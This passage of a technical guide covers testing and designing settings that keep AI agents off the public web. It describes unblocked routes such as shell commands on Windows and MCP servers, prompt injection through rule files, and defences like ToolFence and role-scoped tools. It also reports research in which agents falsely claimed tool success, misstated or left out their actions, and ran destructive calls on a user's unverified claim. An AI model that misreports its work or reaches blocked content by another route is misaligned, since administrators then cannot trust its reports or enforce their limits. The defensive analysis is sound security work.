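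Anthropic's custom roles don't apply to Admins, so administrators who test only from their own accounts may never test the restriction they placed on staff.

Each test also needs a comparison run on an account where the route is allowed. If the agent can't read the page there either, its failure on the restricted account isn't evidence that the restriction works.

| Request in the server log | Code word in the reply | Meaning |
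|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The route is open |
| Yes | No | Something contacted the server, so data could leave, but the text may not have reached the model |
| No | Yes | The text came from a stored copy or another source |
| No | No | The route may be closed, or the agent may not have tried it |

### Four routes on three surfaces

The next table lists the results to expect in Claude Desktop on third-party providers when the administrator has removed both web tools, set the list of allowed hosts to "Allow none" and connected an MCP server that can open public pages. The results are based on Anthropic's December 2026 documentation.

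| Route | Cowork | Code session on a Mac | Code session on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No tool | No tool | No tool |
| Web fetch | No tool | No tool | No tool |
| Shell command | Blocked | Blocked | Page loads |
| MCP server | Page loads | Page loads | Page loads |

The administrator then replaces each expected result with the actual result and marks any combination nobody tried as untested. The outcome is off only if every route is closed on every surface. Here four combinations are open, and an administrator who tried only search and fetch would have missed all of them.

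The pattern also helps locate the cause. If a shell command loads the page only on Windows, the likely cause is the missing sandbox there. An MCP server that loads the page on every surface needs its own restriction.

A full test would add rows for browsers and sub-agents. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported that web search worked in some parts of the product but not others. In *Cursor Agent CLI No Longer Has Access to Web Search*, a user of an October 2025 version found that search had stopped working on the command line but still worked in the desktop app. In *Agent can't web search properly*, a user of a January 2026 test version reported that search worked for main agents but not for their sub-agents. These users had lost a tool they wanted, but a setting meant to block a tool could apply just as unevenly.

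### What the server log can't see

The server log records only live requests for the test page, so it misses searches that a provider answers from its own index. These include OpenAI's offline search and the cached search in Codex. In May 2026, Firecrawl described the Codex cached search as returning snippets from pages indexed in advance.

Fetch can also return stored copies of pages. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* advises developers to turn off the tool's cache when they need current pages. In a test, developers can avoid stored copies by using a new address for each attempt.

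To test search, the administrator can publish a page containing a code word, wait until a search engine lists it, and then ask the agent for the code word without giving the page's address. A quicker way is to ask about something published that morning, which can't be in the model's training data.

Testing with a new page can also make access look more limited than it is. OpenAI's index check, for example, may block the test page but allow the agent to open a well-known site without asking. If the agent can't open the test page, the administrator should also try an established public page and look for its text in the reply.

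The log can also include requests that the agent didn't make, such as when the tester opens the page in a browser. The user-agent, a label that software sends with each request, only sometimes identifies the agent. Claude Desktop includes "Claude" and a version number in this label when it fetches a page in Chat or Cowork. But *Platform Comparisons*, a set of independent tests, found that GitHub Copilot's requests could look like those of a browser or the download program curl. A request for an unguessable address that the tester gave only to the agent is better evidence.

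### Asking the agent what tools it has

Asking the agent whether it can open web pages is much quicker, but the answer is weak evidence. The forum thread *Why is opus 4.5 telling me it does not have the ability* includes a conversation from January 2026 in which a Cursor user asked whether the agent could use the browser tool. The agent said it could and described what the tool did. When the user asked it to open a page, it replied that the browser tools weren't in its list of available functions. The agent explained that its instructions mentioned the browser's MCP servers, so it may have based its first answer on those instructions.

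Agents can also leave out tools they have. Some products with many tools use *tool search*, which keeps most tool definitions out of the model's context until the model searches for them. Nous Research, which makes the open-source Hermes agent, found that models not told about these hidden tools sometimes said a capability didn't exist and other times used the shell instead.

GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has tool search on by default and uses it when the model supports it and enough tools are connected. According to GitHub, the built-in tools always load immediately, so the tools that don't are mostly from MCP servers. Administrators are also more likely to overlook MCP tools, since the vendor's settings may not list them.

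An agent's account of what it just did can be wrong too. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 responses from six models after a tool failed. With no special instructions, the models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. Instructing them to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a stricter requirement about evidence reduced it to 0.8%. A tester who trusted the reply could therefore record a blocked page as open. The code word prevents this, because an agent that never received the page can't guess the word.

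Agents' reports can also omit actions. *Friction Note*, an independent tester's account of how coding agents retrieve web pages, found that the agents' reports sometimes left out repeated reads. It advises, "Don't treat agent reports as complete records of retrieval behavior."

### When the agent doesn't use a tool

An agent may not use a tool it has. In the 2025 Cursor thread *Why agent doesn't use web search anymore*, a user had web search enabled, but the agent searched only when the user typed "@web". In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, another user reported that ChatGPT tried to download pages through a shell with no internet connection instead of using its search tool. Someone watching the downloads fail could easily have concluded that ChatGPT had no web access.

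The wording of a test can also change what the model does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared ordinary task prompts with prompts that asked models to assess whether they needed a tool. The difference in wording affected tool use in up to nearly half of the samples.

Repeating a test helps less than one might expect. Suppose that in each session the agent uses the tool with probability p, independently of the other sessions. The chance of seeing no use in 30 sessions is (1 - p)^30. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

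```
(1 - p)^30 = 0.05
1 - p      = 0.05^(1/30) = 0.905
p          = 0.095
```

After 30 sessions without a use, the agent could still be using the tool in up to about 9.5% of sessions. In a company with 200 such sessions a day, that would be 19 sessions a day. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 sessions without a use. Running 30 sessions for each combination in the table of routes and surfaces would take 360 sessions for a single role.

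The calculation also assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty messages in one conversation aren't independent, because the model can see its earlier answers. And if every test uses an ordinary question, the bound doesn't apply to real sessions in which a page contains hidden instructions to use the tool.

### Calling the tool directly

Calling the tool directly avoids most of this uncertainty. With an MCP server, the administrator can use a test program to call the page-reading tool without involving a model. If the page loads, that one call proves the tool is still reachable. If the server refuses the call because of its policy, that is much stronger evidence that the tool is off than 30 sessions in which the model didn't use it, because software normally applies the same rule each time.

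An administrator usually can't call a product's built-in tools without the model, so the next best test is to name the tool in the prompt, then check the session's log to confirm that the model called it.

Developers who build their own agents can also inspect the tool list in the request sent to the model. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the request contains every tool's full definition, including those of tools that tool search hides from the model. The list in the request is therefore more complete than any the model could give.

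A tool missing from the list might still run when called by name, as in mcp-server-kubernetes, so developers should test the call as well.

### PromptArmor's blocklist test

PromptArmor tested several of Anthropic's controls for its guide to Cowork. It noted that the blocklist, which sets the sites Claude in Chrome should never open, "did not appear to restrict access." It also reported "inconsistent behavior" from the site lists and from the setting that allows or denies all sites by default.

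The guide doesn't give the number of attempts, the extension version or the test date, so its note is a reason for administrators to test the blocklist themselves rather than proof that it fails. The note was still in the June 12 update. Anthropic's release notes from then until November 6 don't mention a fix, though a vendor can fix a fault without announcing it. On another page, PromptArmor warns against using the extension for clinical documentation without a strict blocklist, so it seems to consider the list useful.

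A server log can show a request for a blocked page even when the block worked. According to Anthropic's current guide for administrators, if a user types a blocked address into Cowork's built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner saying the organization has blocked the site, but Claude's tools don't work on it. A tester should therefore have Claude open the page and then check for the code word. This behavior may not explain PromptArmor's result, which concerned the Chrome extension.

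A faulty blocklist could also appear to work. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an automated check reviews actions such as opening a new site and blocks those that don't match the user's request. That check might stop Claude from opening the test page even if the blocklist did nothing. To find out which one blocked the page, the tester can remove the site from the blocklist and repeat the same prompt. If Claude then opens the page, the blocklist probably stopped it the first time.

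### Testing whether a permission is needed

AuthorityLens measured what agents can do with their permissions, and in *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents need those permissions. Their system examines rule files, which contain a software project's instructions for coding agents and can also contain prompt injections.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive first. To do this, the agent needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the destination.

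Aletheia uses a language model to turn the rule file into a list of permissions. It runs the task once with all of them, then once more for each permission, with only that permission removed. Every run starts from the same copy of the project and includes the same instructions, so the agent still sees the request to upload the archive. A sandbox enforces the missing permission. Aletheia treats a permission as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

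```
the run with all permissions passes the task's tests
the run without this permission also passes
removing the permission actually reduced the agent's access
```

The third condition excludes removals that don't change what the agent can access. If the agent loses permission to read one file but can still read the whole folder, a successful run isn't evidence that it didn't need the file. Administrators can make a similar mistake when they remove fetch, see that staff can still do their work, and conclude that nobody needed web access. The agent may have been reading the same pages through its shell.

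Shi and colleagues tested 314 rule files containing attacks and 85 benign ones. Aletheia flagged all the attacks and three (3.5%) of the benign files. Testing a benign file took an average of 44 seconds and cost about $0.22.

Every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires so little access that almost any other permission is unnecessary, which makes these attacks easier to detect. Attacks would be harder to detect in a task that involves publishing software, because a legitimate upload and a malicious one might need similar permissions.

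The results also apply to only one permission at a time. An agent with two editing tools may still work when either one is removed but fail when both are. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason.

### What product logs record

Product logs can show attempts that never reached the test server. Cowork can export activity records through OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data, but according to Anthropic, it sends nothing until an administrator provides a destination address.

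By default, current versions of Claude Desktop export only metadata. The log can show that a tool ran and whether it succeeded, but not which address it opened. An administrator has to turn on the toolDetails option on each device to record addresses, search terms and shell commands. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, described Cowork's records as including full detail, possibly because older versions exported more.

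| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test server's log | Live requests for the test page | Stored copies, indexed search results and blocked attempts |
| Cowork's default records | Which tools ran and whether they succeeded | Addresses and search terms |
| Cowork's records with toolDetails | The inputs to each tool | Sites that a program contacts without naming them in the command |
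| Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions | Sessions on some surfaces and cloud services |

Anthropic notes that Cowork's export settings don't apply to sessions in the desktop app's Code tab. An administrator who searches the exported records for web fetches could therefore find none even if agents in Code sessions are opening web pages.

Cowork also records decisions about whether a tool may run, which can show why a test call failed. In its automatic approval mode, Cowork refuses a call if the AI reviewer is unavailable or doesn't give a usable answer. The test server receives no request, just as if the administrator's restriction had worked, but the same call might succeed later. Scheduled tasks can also mislead a tester. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, a scheduled task in automatic approval mode skips calls to any web tool the user has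 set to "Always ask", because nobody is there to approve them.

According to PromptArmor's June guide, Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records for audits, didn't cover Cowork. Anthropic has since announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the API covers Cowork in a beta for Enterprise customers. The beta's transcripts include prompts, replies and calls to web and MCP tools. The beta excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

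### When to repeat the tests

An administrator should repeat the tests after changing a setting, updating the software or connecting a new MCP server. Vendors also change products on their own servers, and the customer may not see a new version number, so it makes sense to test on a regular schedule too.

The list of surfaces needs updating too. In July 2026, Anthropic began offering Cowork on the web and on phones through cloud sessions. Tests written in June would have covered only the desktop app, so an administrator could have rerun them all in August and gotten the same results without testing the cloud sessions.

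## Designing settings that match what an agent can do

Testing can show that an agent can still do something a setting was meant to disable, but only the vendor can change what the setting controls. A vendor can define a setting by tool, by feature or by outcome, and each choice leaves different gaps.

Suppose a company wants to keep public web text from reaching its agent, but staff need the agent to read the internal documentation site. The agent has web search, a fetch tool that accepts any address, and a shell with a network connection.

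### Three ways to define a setting

| Setting defined by | What the vendor has to maintain | What can go wrong with a new tool | What customers can't set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A switch and an accurate description for each tool | It opens a new route if it is on by default | Partial use of a tool that is either on or off |
| Feature | A list of the tools behind each feature | It stays on if developers forget to add it to the list | One tool from a group without the others |
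| Outcome | A record of each tool's possible results, and a block on every route | It doesn't work until someone records what it can do | Use of tools whose results nobody can list in advance |

If each tool has only an on/off switch, the company can't let the agent use fetch to open the documentation without also letting it open public pages. The company could instead connect an MCP server that opens only the documentation site, then turn off search, fetch and the shell. That works until the vendor adds another web tool, such as one that watches pages for changes, and turns it on by default.

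A feature switch would cover the page watcher if the vendor's developers put it in the right group. Kiro's single switch for search and fetch is a small example of this design. But a "Web access" switch would also remove fetch for the documentation site, and the law firm described earlier couldn't turn off search and still let staff paste links. The shell would probably belong to another feature, such as running code, so it would probably stay on.

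Outcome settings could match the company's request directly, with "Public web content" off and "Internal documentation" on. The vendor would have to define "public". The company could list its own sites, and the software would treat every other site as public. An employee could still copy text from a public website into the documentation, so the setting would control where the agent reads text but not who first wrote it.

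Naming a switch for an outcome also commits the vendor to more than naming it for a tool. If the shell can still download public pages, "Public web content: off" is false, while "Web search: off" is true but doesn't mention the shell's access. A vendor that can't block every route to public web content should use the narrower name.

Codex combines settings for tools with rules for network destinations. The example below adapts OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample Codex configuration from September 2026. The address in the last line stands for the company's documentation server.

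```toml
web_search = "disabled"
default_permissions = "workspace"

[features]
network_proxy = true

[permissions.workspace.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.workspace.network.domains]
"10.0.4.20" = "allow"
```

This comes close to what the company wants, because shell commands can reach the documentation but not public sites. Codex blocks private addresses by default, so the company has to list the server's exact address. Without the network_proxy line, Codex ignores the list of sites, and the "enabled" line gives commands direct network access.

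According to the sample, "Web search, apps, connectors, and MCP servers use separate controls," so the company would also have to check each of those.

### Declaring what each tool can do

An outcome setting can cover tools that don't exist yet if developers have to declare the *effects* of each tool, meaning the kinds of result it can produce. The software compares the declaration with the settings:

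```
if the tool has no declared effects:     refuse
if any declared effect is turned off:    refuse
otherwise:                               permit
```

For the company, the rule gives these results:

| Tool | Declared effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Reads the public web | Refused |
| Documentation reader | Reads internal documentation | Permitted |
| File editor | Changes project files | Permitted |
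| Web fetch | Reads the public web and internal documentation | Refused |
| New page watcher | None declared | Refused |
| Shell | Depends on the command | See below |

The rule's first line applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so a tool doesn't run if its developer forgot to declare its effects.

The rule blocks web fetch because one of the tool's two effects is turned off, even though the company needs the other. The vendor can fix this by assigning effects to individual calls. A fetch from the documentation server then counts as reading internal documentation, and any other fetch counts as reading the public web. The software has to check the address again after every redirect, because an internal page could redirect to a public one.

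This approach is weakest for the shell, because the shell's effects depend on the programs it runs, including ones the agent writes during the session. If the developer declares every possible effect, the software blocks the shell whenever any outcome is turned off, which would make a coding agent much less useful. If the developer declares only "runs commands", the software allows the shell, and the agent can still download public pages.

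The vendor could instead restrict the shell so that a narrower declaration is true. If a sandbox lets commands connect only to the documentation server, no command can download a public page directly. The declaration then applies to the shell only when it runs in the sandbox. On a Windows laptop where the sandbox doesn't run, the software should assume the shell can reach the public web and block the shell.

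*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the open-source security community OWASP, recommends avoiding "open-ended" tools where possible, such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL. If an application only needs to write a file, OWASP suggests building a tool that does only that. This is good advice for a customer support agent, but it is harder to follow for a coding agent, which has to run whatever programs a project uses.

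### Effect labels in MCP

MCP already has a limited form of declared effects. A server can attach four hints to a tool, covering whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an "open world" of outside parties (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

If a server provides no hints about a tool, the standard's defaults describe the worst case. These defaults give less protection than refusing the tool would, because most products use the hints to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. Products also vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

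The open-world hint comes closest to the company's requirement, but the word "external" in its definition is ambiguous. It might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, so two developers could label the same documentation reader differently. The read-only hint doesn't help, because a tool that opens public pages doesn't change anything and so counts as read-only. A product that automatically approves read-only tools could therefore approve fetches from any site.

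A declaration can also be false. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the standard tells developers not to rely on hints from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

Hints from an untrusted server can still help when they make a product more cautious, because a malicious server gains nothing by falsely marking its tool as dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval when an MCP tool's hints mark it as destructive, even if another hint marks it as read-only.

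Developers can also make honest mistakes. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes how the company, which connects agents to business software, reduced the work of writing hints by hand. Each action in its catalog now has a declared effect (read, write, delete, search or execute), and its software derives the MCP hints from that effect. But "read" could mean opening a public page or an internal one, so the company in the example would need more specific labels.

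### Checking a tool's inputs

The fetch tool in the example needs a rule about which addresses it can fetch, because permission to use the tool is too broad. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tests a system that checks a tool's inputs to stop prompt injections.

Before the agent starts, a separate language model receives the user's request and a reviewed list of tools with their effects, but no web pages or other outside text. It then writes a set of permissions. Each permission specifies one tool, the allowed sources of its sensitive inputs and, for most actions, how many times the agent may use it. Conventional software checks every call against these permissions.

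For example, if the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, ToolFence permits one payment of that amount to that recipient. If hidden text causes the agent to try to pay Mallory instead, ToolFence blocks the payment because the recipient doesn't match. When the agent needs a tool that the original permissions don't cover, another model reviews the call and can add a permission.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with injected instructions, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 0%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. In a subset of 200 cases, ToolFence increased the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

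ToolFence did less well on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over many steps. It reduced the attack success rate there from 76.3% to 29.4% on the same model.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the model Llama 3.3 70B and a third benchmark:

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% |
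| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on inputs | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without permissions added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

Nearly five times as many attacks succeeded without the checks on inputs. The agent completed fewer tasks with only the original permissions than with no defense, because the software blocked legitimate steps that the first model hadn't predicted. Administrators who write fixed lists of permitted actions could have the same problem.

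In another test, permissions that named only the tool let through about 89% of unauthorized calls. That figure is high partly because the test included calls that used a permission at the wrong stage or too many times, which a check on the tool's name can't detect. With every check in place, five of the 285 unauthorized calls got through, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

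The ToolFence experiments tested prompt injections, not administrator settings. ToolFence bases permissions on what the user asks for, so it would presumably permit the agent to fetch a public page if an employee asked for one. To block this, the company would need a fixed rule that overrides the request. ToolFence can take rules from the application that runs it, but the experiments didn't test such a rule.

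Checking inputs helps less with a shell than with a payment tool, because a payment tool has separate inputs for the recipient and the amount, while a shell may receive an entire program as one piece of text.

### Modes and rules in the runtime

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that could enforce the company's fixed rule. Agentao runs an agent in one of four modes: read-only, workspace-write, full-access or plan. The application that uses Agentao can add rules based on the tool's name, its inputs and the state of the session.

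Agentao first refuses a set of actions that it always treats as unsafe. In read-only mode, it then refuses any tool that isn't marked as read-only. Next it applies any bans for the current run, followed by the application's rules and the mode's own rules. Within the application's rules, the first match decides, so the company could write:

```
allow   web fetch, if the address is on the documentation site
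deny    web fetch
deny    web search
```

Putting the second rule first would block the documentation too. Read-only mode can't replace these rules, because it is meant to allow reading and searching.

Agentao refuses tools it doesn't recognize, but it doesn't fully implement the rule about undeclared effects. In the published procedure, a registered tool that matches no rule runs without confirmation unless its own description requires it. The new page watcher could therefore run if the mode's rules didn't cover it. The company could prevent this by allowing only tools it has reviewed and adding a final rule that denies everything else.

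When Agentao refuses a call, it also instructs the model not to attempt the action another way. This instruction might reduce the switching to broader tools that Yang and colleagues observed, but the model may not follow it.

Jin and colleagues present three example workflows but don't measure completed tasks, enforcement errors or added delay. One example has a weak rule that lets a support agent send a reply automatically if a confidence value is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so a model misled by a customer's message could supply a high one.

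### Tools delivered by role

Another way to handle new tools is to make them available only through roles. The company could create a "Documentation" role containing only the documentation reader, and the page watcher would stay unavailable until someone added it to a role.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tests this design in a system called Skilder. The agent connects to one MCP server and at first sees only a short list of roles and four general tools. Loading a role gives the agent that role's instructions and access to its tools. The server refuses calls to any other tool, and the agent can't load roles outside the limits set for the session.

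In one test scenario, a user claimed to have a manager's spoken approval to delete accounts. When the model had every tool at once, a destructive call ran in 23 of 60 trials. With Skilder, no destructive call ran, because the session's roles didn't include the administrative tools.

This result, like Uppala's 0%, follows mostly from the design. A system of several specialist agents also prevented every deletion once the researchers removed the administrative specialist, so the limit on roles mattered more than how Skilder delivers tools.

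Agents completed fewer tasks with Skilder, succeeding in 198 of 240 trials across four ordinary support scenarios, compared with 229 when they had every tool. Most of the difference came from two of the six models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Ministral 3 14B, which often failed to load roles or use their tools correctly. The other four models succeeded in 157 of 160 trials with Skilder and 159 with every tool.

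With 225 tools, a simple customer lookup took 9,084 tokens using Skilder, compared with 51,330 when the model received every tool's definition. The two approaches used about the same number of tokens with 30 tools, and Skilder used more with 15.

In another scenario, the agent's role limited refunds to $500, and a user asked for $1,200. Skilder never allowed a refund above the limit, but in nine of 60 trials the agent issued a smaller refund that nobody had requested. The setting enforced the limit but not the company's policy of passing the request to someone with more authority.

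Stettler and colleagues work for the company that makes Skilder. They tested a simulated version with made-up tool results, and didn't test whether administrators would put tools in the right roles. If someone added an unrestricted shell to the "Documentation" role, the agent could again read public pages.

### Guidance from OWASP and Microsoft

OWASP uses the term "excessive functionality" for tools or functions that an agent doesn't need. Its 2025 guidance gives the example of a plugin that developers tried and replaced but left available to the agent. It also advises against giving a URL-fetching tool to an agent that doesn't need one.

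OWASP also recommends enforcing permissions in the systems that tools connect to, instead of relying on the model. In the example, the documentation site should check which pages the employee may read. Otherwise, a documentation-reading tool whose account has broad access could show employees pages they couldn't open themselves.

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications that use language models (OWASP, 2026). Excessive agency, the broader category that includes excessive functionality, moved from sixth place to third, according to a statement by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity in OWASP's announcement.

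The same announcement said that OWASP had received a new standard, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, as a donation. ACS defines how agent products let outside software apply policies while an agent runs. Under the standard, organizations should also be able to see what agents are, "what they can access" and what they did. This supports the case for showing administrators the effective tool set, although OWASP's summary doesn't specify what a settings page should contain.

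Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same initials, is in public preview. It defines eight points at which an application can request a policy decision, including before a tool call and after the result arrives. If the policy software has an error, it returns a refusal.

The company could use the check after a tool call to withhold text retrieved from public pages, whichever tool was used. This would match the intended outcome more closely than a switch for one tool, but it wouldn't prevent leaks because the request would already have reached the public site. The application would also have to identify the source of the text, which is difficult when a shell command returns it without a label.

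### What a settings page could show

A settings page could list the known routes to each outcome along with its switch. For the company, the entry for public web content might look like this:

| Public web content: not fully off | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Blocked | The administrator removed the tool |
| Web fetch | Blocked | The tool accepts only the documentation site |
| Shell on Mac | Blocked | The sandbox permits only the documentation site |
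| Shell on Windows | Open | The sandbox doesn't run |
| Invoice MCP server | Unknown | Another company runs it |

The software would have to calculate this table for a particular role and surface, using the settings in force. It should keep "unknown" separate from "blocked". The page should list the invoice server so that the administrator can decide whether to trust it. If every listed route is blocked, the page should still show only "no known route" unless a network restriction rules out unlisted routes.

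Anthropic's "View effective role" already shows which role grants each capability, and Agentao reports its active permissions to the application that runs it. Both describe permissions, so an administrator still has to work out which outcomes those permissions allow.

A reasonable objection is that more detail will confuse people. Covering five routes on three surfaces for four roles would take 60 entries for a single outcome. Administrators might skim them, as many users skim permission prompts, and miss the one that matters.

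The page could avoid this by showing one line for each outcome and opening the full table on request. Each line would have to include any exception, such as "Off, except on Windows", because an administrator who saw only "Off" would have no reason to look further. This takes a few more words than an ordinary switch, but the administrator wouldn't have to discover the exception by testing.

It is still unclear whether administrators would understand such a page. Vendors could test this by showing it to some administrators, asking them whether the agent could open a public page in several situations, and comparing their answers with what the software does.
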